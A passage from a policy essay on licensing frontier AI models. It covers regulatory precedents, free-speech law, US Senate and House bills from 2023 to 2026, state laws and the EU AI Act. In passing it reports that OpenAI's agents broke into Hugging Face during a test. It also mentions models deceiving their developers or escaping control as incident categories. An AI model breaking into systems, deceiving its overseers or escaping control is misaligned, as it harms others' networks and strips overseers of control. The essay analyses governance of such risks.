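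The government licensed reactors and aircraft for decades before it had the risk figures now associated with them. This weakens the objection, often made by critics of AI licensing, that there is nothing precise to measure yet. Russell's account of tightening standards leaves out the early years, when reactor engineers followed design rules and allowed large safety margins without calculating the overall chance of an accident. An AI licence could begin the same way, with rules on security, testing and reporting.

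But engineers understood reactors and wings far better than AI researchers understand their models. Aircraft standards also deal mainly with accidents. Certifying a plane's design does not ensure that it won't be hijacked, so airports need separate security. Misuse of AI is closer to hijacking, so low failure rates in normal use would be weak evidence that a model is safe from misuse.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether approval like that for drugs would suit frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell find several reasons to think that a simple copy would fit badly:

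- it is hard to define the product that the agency would approve;
- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms;
- the risks may spread from one place to another.

Cost is another difference. Guha and colleagues cite a median of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, from a study of 63 products approved between 2009 and 2018. Much of that pays for research and failed drugs, so it doesn't measure the cost of approval alone, but few AI start-ups could afford a process that expensive.

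The pathogen rules come closest to the biological danger. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture register laboratories that hold the listed organisms, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. The programme controls possession of the organisms. Laboratories do not have to estimate the chance of an outbreak, and nobody needs permission to read or write about how the diseases work.

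Guha and colleagues argue that poorly regulated laboratories may be a better target than language models, since much of the relevant information is already public. Like DNA screening, tighter control of laboratories would work regardless of which model an attacker used, but it would do nothing about cyberattacks.

An AI law could apply the pathogen rules to a model that has already proved dangerous. Alder would need permission to hold the model's parameters, and would have to protect them and let officials check the staff who could copy them. Deciding which models to list would be difficult, because no quick test shows whether a file of parameters can guide a novice through making anthrax, whereas a standard test can identify anthrax in a sample. The file also stores knowledge, so a rule against possessing or publishing it would restrict knowledge as well as a dangerous object.

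### Software as speech

In 2023 Amodei called his preferred system "basically prior restraint", which in American law means stopping people from speaking before a court has found their speech unlawful. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraint than of punishment afterwards. If a model or its answers count as speech, requiring a licence to release the model may be a prior restraint in this legal sense.

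The nearest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a licence under export rules to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and had too few safeguards. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

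People do not read a model's parameters to learn the author's ideas, as they might read source code, so a government could more easily defend licensing parameters against a free-speech objection. A model's answers are harder to separate from speech, because users read them as they would a book. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but that single ruling does little to settle the question.

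*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines the legal risks of model licensing and concludes that the First Amendment may give some protection to algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. That conclusion seems right for the dangers senators discussed. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which suggests that courts may accept a restraint if the feared harm is grave enough. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A licensing requirement for AI would likewise be harder to defend if the same biological advice were already available in a library or from another company's model.

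A cyber threshold would probably be easier to defend in court than a biological one, because a model that breaks into a computer is doing more than producing text, which is all it does when it explains a laboratory procedure. Rules for models that run on the developer's own computers should also be easier to defend than a ban on publishing parameters, which looks more like the restriction Bernstein challenged.

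A licensing law's procedure matters as much as its threshold. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. If judges applied the same rules to AI, a licensing law could not make Alder prove that its model was safe before publishing the parameters. The licensing authority would have to prove that the model was dangerous, which current biological tests often cannot do.

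*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* also finds that the government must clearly define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. Suppose Alder spends $500 million on training and the agency then revokes its licence. If Alder already has such an interest, it is entitled to a fair procedure, normally including notice and a chance to respond. The agency would also need clear authority from Congress. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Bengio's idea of a regulator that keeps changing the definition of a dangerous system would work only if the statute expressly gave it that power.

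## What did lawmakers adopt instead of licensing?

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor any of the three states with frontier AI laws required a licence for a frontier model. Those states, California, New York and Illinois, make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union has gone further since August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, but developers don't need its permission to release one. In Congress, successive proposals from 2023 to 2025 scaled back licensing. The idea returned after the AI incidents of 2026, and a Senate bill introduced on 3 December would require approval before release.

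### How the Senate's licence shrank

Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2023 framework would have created a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Companies would have had to register with this body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or if their models were used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents.

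The framework named GPT-4 only as an example, so the developer of a slightly weaker model could not have known whether it needed a licence. It also left out biological weapons and cyberattacks, although the senators had heard Amodei's warning six weeks earlier. The harms it named included deepfakes, election interference and violations of privacy. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year. He and Hawley did not introduce their bill on testing frontier models until 2025.

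Four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a plan to address the weapons risks in April 2024. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) describes the plan, which covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A developer would have had to notify the government before training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and obtain a licence before releasing it. Officials would have considered only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four threats.

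The licence would have had tiers. A low-risk model could have been licensed for open-source release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use. This was a better design than simply approving or refusing each model. Developers later restricted the models that were best at hacking in much the same way, though no law required it.

The four senators left open who would issue the licences, offering four options: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a new body made up of several agencies. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Jack Reed's office, quotes Romney calling the proposal a "starting point for discussion".

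By December 2024 the group, which Maggie Hassan had joined, had turned the framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It chose the Commerce Department and dropped the licence. The process would have worked like this:

1. A new office in the department designs a standard test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
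2. The developer runs the test on its own model and sends the office the results, with notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. If the office finds that the developer has not reduced the risks enough, it may prohibit the release.

Under this bill Alder, the hypothetical developer, could have released its model unless officials prohibited it. The text did not require Alder to wait out the 90 days, though the Secretary of Commerce could have set timelines by regulation. An office with too few experts would therefore have let models through by doing nothing. Defying a prohibition would have been a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

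The bill's best idea was to define "baseline risk" as a person's ability to create a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". This would have written marginal risk into law. It also dealt with the problem of a rising baseline by excluding competitors' frontier models, though weaker AI models, including open-weight ones below the threshold, would still have counted toward the baseline.

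The bill also covered models designed for biology, but only above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a thousand times the level President Biden's 2023 order set for them. Nearly all biological design models would have fallen below that threshold. The sponsors introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

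Hawley and Blumenthal's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), followed in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, including source code and parameters. Releasing a system without taking part would cost at least $1 million a day.

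The bill does not let the department refuse a release because of the test results, so a model could fail every test and still go on sale as long as its developer had cooperated. The senators who had put a licence first on their list in 2023 now asked the department to recommend "licensing requirements", among other forms of oversight, within 360 days of the law's passage. This was reasonable given how little anyone could measure, but it would leave the decision about licensing to another Congress.

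The bill refers to a risk of "weaponization" by foreign adversaries or terrorists and to threats to critical infrastructure, but it does not name biological weapons. Its definition of losing control of a system is very broad. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include a chatbot that wrote 600 words when asked for 500.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who would decide | Permission needed? | Fate |
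|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or high-risk uses | A new independent body | Yes, a licence | Not enacted |
| Framework of Romney and colleagues, April 2024 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if general-purpose or intended for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | Left open | Yes, a licence before release | Became the December bill |
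| Bill of December 2024 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with similar conditions | An office in the Commerce Department | No, but the office could prohibit a release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2025 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The Energy Department | No, but developers would have to join the testing programme | No action after referral to committee, as of June 2026 |

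Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) records that the last bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### OpenAI's changes of position

Altman testified on 8 May 2025 to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who opposed heavy regulation. When senators asked about government approval before release, Altman said it would be disastrous for America's lead, though he still accepted that some regulation was sensible if it did not slow companies down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* places OpenAI's early support for licensing in a period in 2023 when safety was a priority for many governments and developers. By 2025 the federal government was more worried about overregulation.

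Politics may explain when Altman changed his position, but the evidence about models does not. In 2023 he had told Hirono that licensing was for models more powerful than those that existed then. By his own argument, the case for licensing should have grown stronger as models approached the abilities he had named. Within three months of his 2025 testimony, Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken new precautions against their models being used to make biological weapons.

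OpenAI moved back towards regulation after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Such rules need not include a licence, but if a public authority judged the proof of safeguards that Altman and Brockman proposed on 1 December, the result would be close to what Altman asked for in 2023.

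### State laws and companies' own plans

California came closest to stopping dangerous releases with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks, add safeguards and undergo outside audits. They could not have released or used a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill would not have created a licence, because developers would have judged the risk first and the state's attorney general could then have challenged their judgement in court.

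Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to singling out the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but is much less strict on developers. His objection to targeting models by size therefore seems to have mattered less than what the vetoed bill would have required developers to do.

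SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but it does not ban dangerous releases. These developers must also report on each new frontier model at release and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who raise concerns. Each violation of these rules can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

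The protection depends heavily on what the company chooses to promise. Suppose Alder promises in its plan not to release a model that helps novices make biological weapons until outside experts have approved the safeguards. If it releases the model without that approval, the attorney general can take it to court. If Alder promises only that managers will "consider" the test results, it can legally release the model once they have done so. It can also weaken the plan later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

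A developer therefore takes less legal risk by writing a vague plan than a demanding one. Publishing the plans weakens this incentive somewhat, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare them, and the law penalises false statements about catastrophic risk. The fine is a weak deterrent. The heavier duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue.

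New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended version follows California's law closely. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

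Illinois was the third state to act, with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the states' laws and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California turned to auditing in 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. As originally written, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Better auditors would make it easier to check whether a company follows its plan, but an auditor who finds a problem cannot stop a release unless another law gives someone that power.

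The incident-reporting rules also have a gap. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California and New York generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if actual harm occurs, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an AI agent broke into another company's network but hurt nobody, the break-in might not qualify, even though near misses are among the most useful events for a regulator to learn about. A draft federal law that FPF compares with the state laws would not require actual harm.

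### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by red teaming, and to reduce any serious risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Alder has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

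These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it has serious and well-founded concerns about a model, it can ask the developer to reduce the risks. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder has a turnover of €10 billion, the fine could be as much as €300 million. In California, breaking its own plan would cost Alder up to $1 million per violation.

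The EU AI Act's main weakness against the dangers raised in the 2023 hearings is timing, because the European Commission may have little evidence about a model until Europeans are using it. This matters most for open-weight models, since a recall barely affects copies that people have already downloaded. Developers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

The table compares SB 1047 with the laws that lawmakers adopted. It shows how each describes the two dangers.

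| Law | Kind of duty | Biological harm | Cyber harm | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Testing, audit and a ban on unreasonable risk | Mass casualties from a weapon the model helps create or use | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure | Yes, a court |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, incident reports and following a published plan | "Expert-level assistance" with a weapon, contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, on the same scale | No direct power |
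| New York RAISE Act | As in California, with faster incident reports | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | No direct power |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Yes, the Commission, usually after release |

California's wording fits biology better than cyber. On biology, it accounts for marginal risk by excluding information available in much the same form from sources other than AI models. But its cyber clause covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main decisions, so a similar campaign might fall outside the clause however much damage it did. The EU's wording has no such gap because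 it describes what a model makes possible, regardless of how closely a person supervises it.

### The White House accord

President Trump's administration has preferred agreements with companies to laws. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and leaves room for later regulation.

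The accord resembles the pledges that seven companies made to President Biden in 2023, which Blumenthal called unenforceable. The accord has since become somewhat more specific. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new body for AI policy, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A company that misses the deadline breaks no law, but it may annoy a president who can do it great harm in other ways. That gives companies a real incentive to comply, though it depends on what the president wants at the time.

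Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. She told AP that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. This difficulty affects compulsory audits as much as voluntary ones, but an auditor with legal rights can at least insist on seeing the model.

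### Licensing returns to Congress

By December 2026, Congress had several proposals before it that would let the government stop a model. They differ mainly in who makes that decision and how early.

| Proposal | Permission before release? | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Yes | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced 3 December |
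| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Yes, and authorisation to develop | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | In committee |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Yes for high-risk systems, and a charter for the company | Congress or a new charter authority | Framework only |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | No, but models must meet federal standards | The Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft |
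| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No | The Secretary of Commerce | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | No | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to what Altman described in 2023. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. They add that this would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does. The comparison is only partly right, because the June order made the reviews voluntary, so companies can now choose not to wait for the government, which a licence would not allow.

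The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a much stricter bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Developers would need authorisation to build certain advanced models and approval to release them. The bill would pause some advanced development and permanently ban superintelligence, and people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

Like Graham, Pramila Jayapal wants to license companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter and renew it every 10 years. The framework does not define "AI company". Having Congress vote on individual companies would also make a licence depend more on lobbying than on test results, which is close to the capture Hawley warned about.

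The SAFE AI Act has no licence, but it may be stricter in practice than the MONITOR Act. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the plan in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers use them. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and officials could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. These powers would reach further into a company's work than a release-only licence would.

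Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. If AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time for cyber skills continued to hold, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold over those 18 months ($2^{18/4.7} \approx 14$), and test standards that officials wrote at the start would be badly out of date when they first applied.

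Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets the trigger at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting both a model's first training run and later substantial changes. This would make it harder for developers to stay under the threshold by moving work to a later stage. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, for which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* gives a threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over three years and $50 million in revenue. These companies would have to publish a safety framework, register, and have an independent audit every year.

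The FRONTIER Act is mostly a disclosure and audit law, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This emergency power could have covered the training and testing in which the worst incidents of 2026 occurred, if officials had known about them in time and judged the risk serious enough.

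The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the most serious of those incidents, the attack on Hugging Face. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The attack started in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also applies only if an operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model might be exempt in its first months, when its dangers are least understood.

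Anthropic's draft would make it hardest for the government to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and could ask only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

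Involving a judge would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, make the law easier to defend under the First Amendment, and put the burden of proof on the government. The draft is much narrower than the power to block training that Amodei, Anthropic's own chief executive, called for in the same month.

Another key disagreement is whether a federal law should override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override them in exchange for a duty of care on AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but if the federal power turned out to be weak or unused, states could not make up for it. By December, the MONITOR, SAFE and revised FRONTIER proposals all left stronger state laws in place. Maria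 Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had meanwhile released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects of all these proposals. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a licensing law, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Hashim and colleagues counted only one of the three leading bills, the SAFE AI Act, as bipartisan, and it had a single Republican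 sponsor. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.
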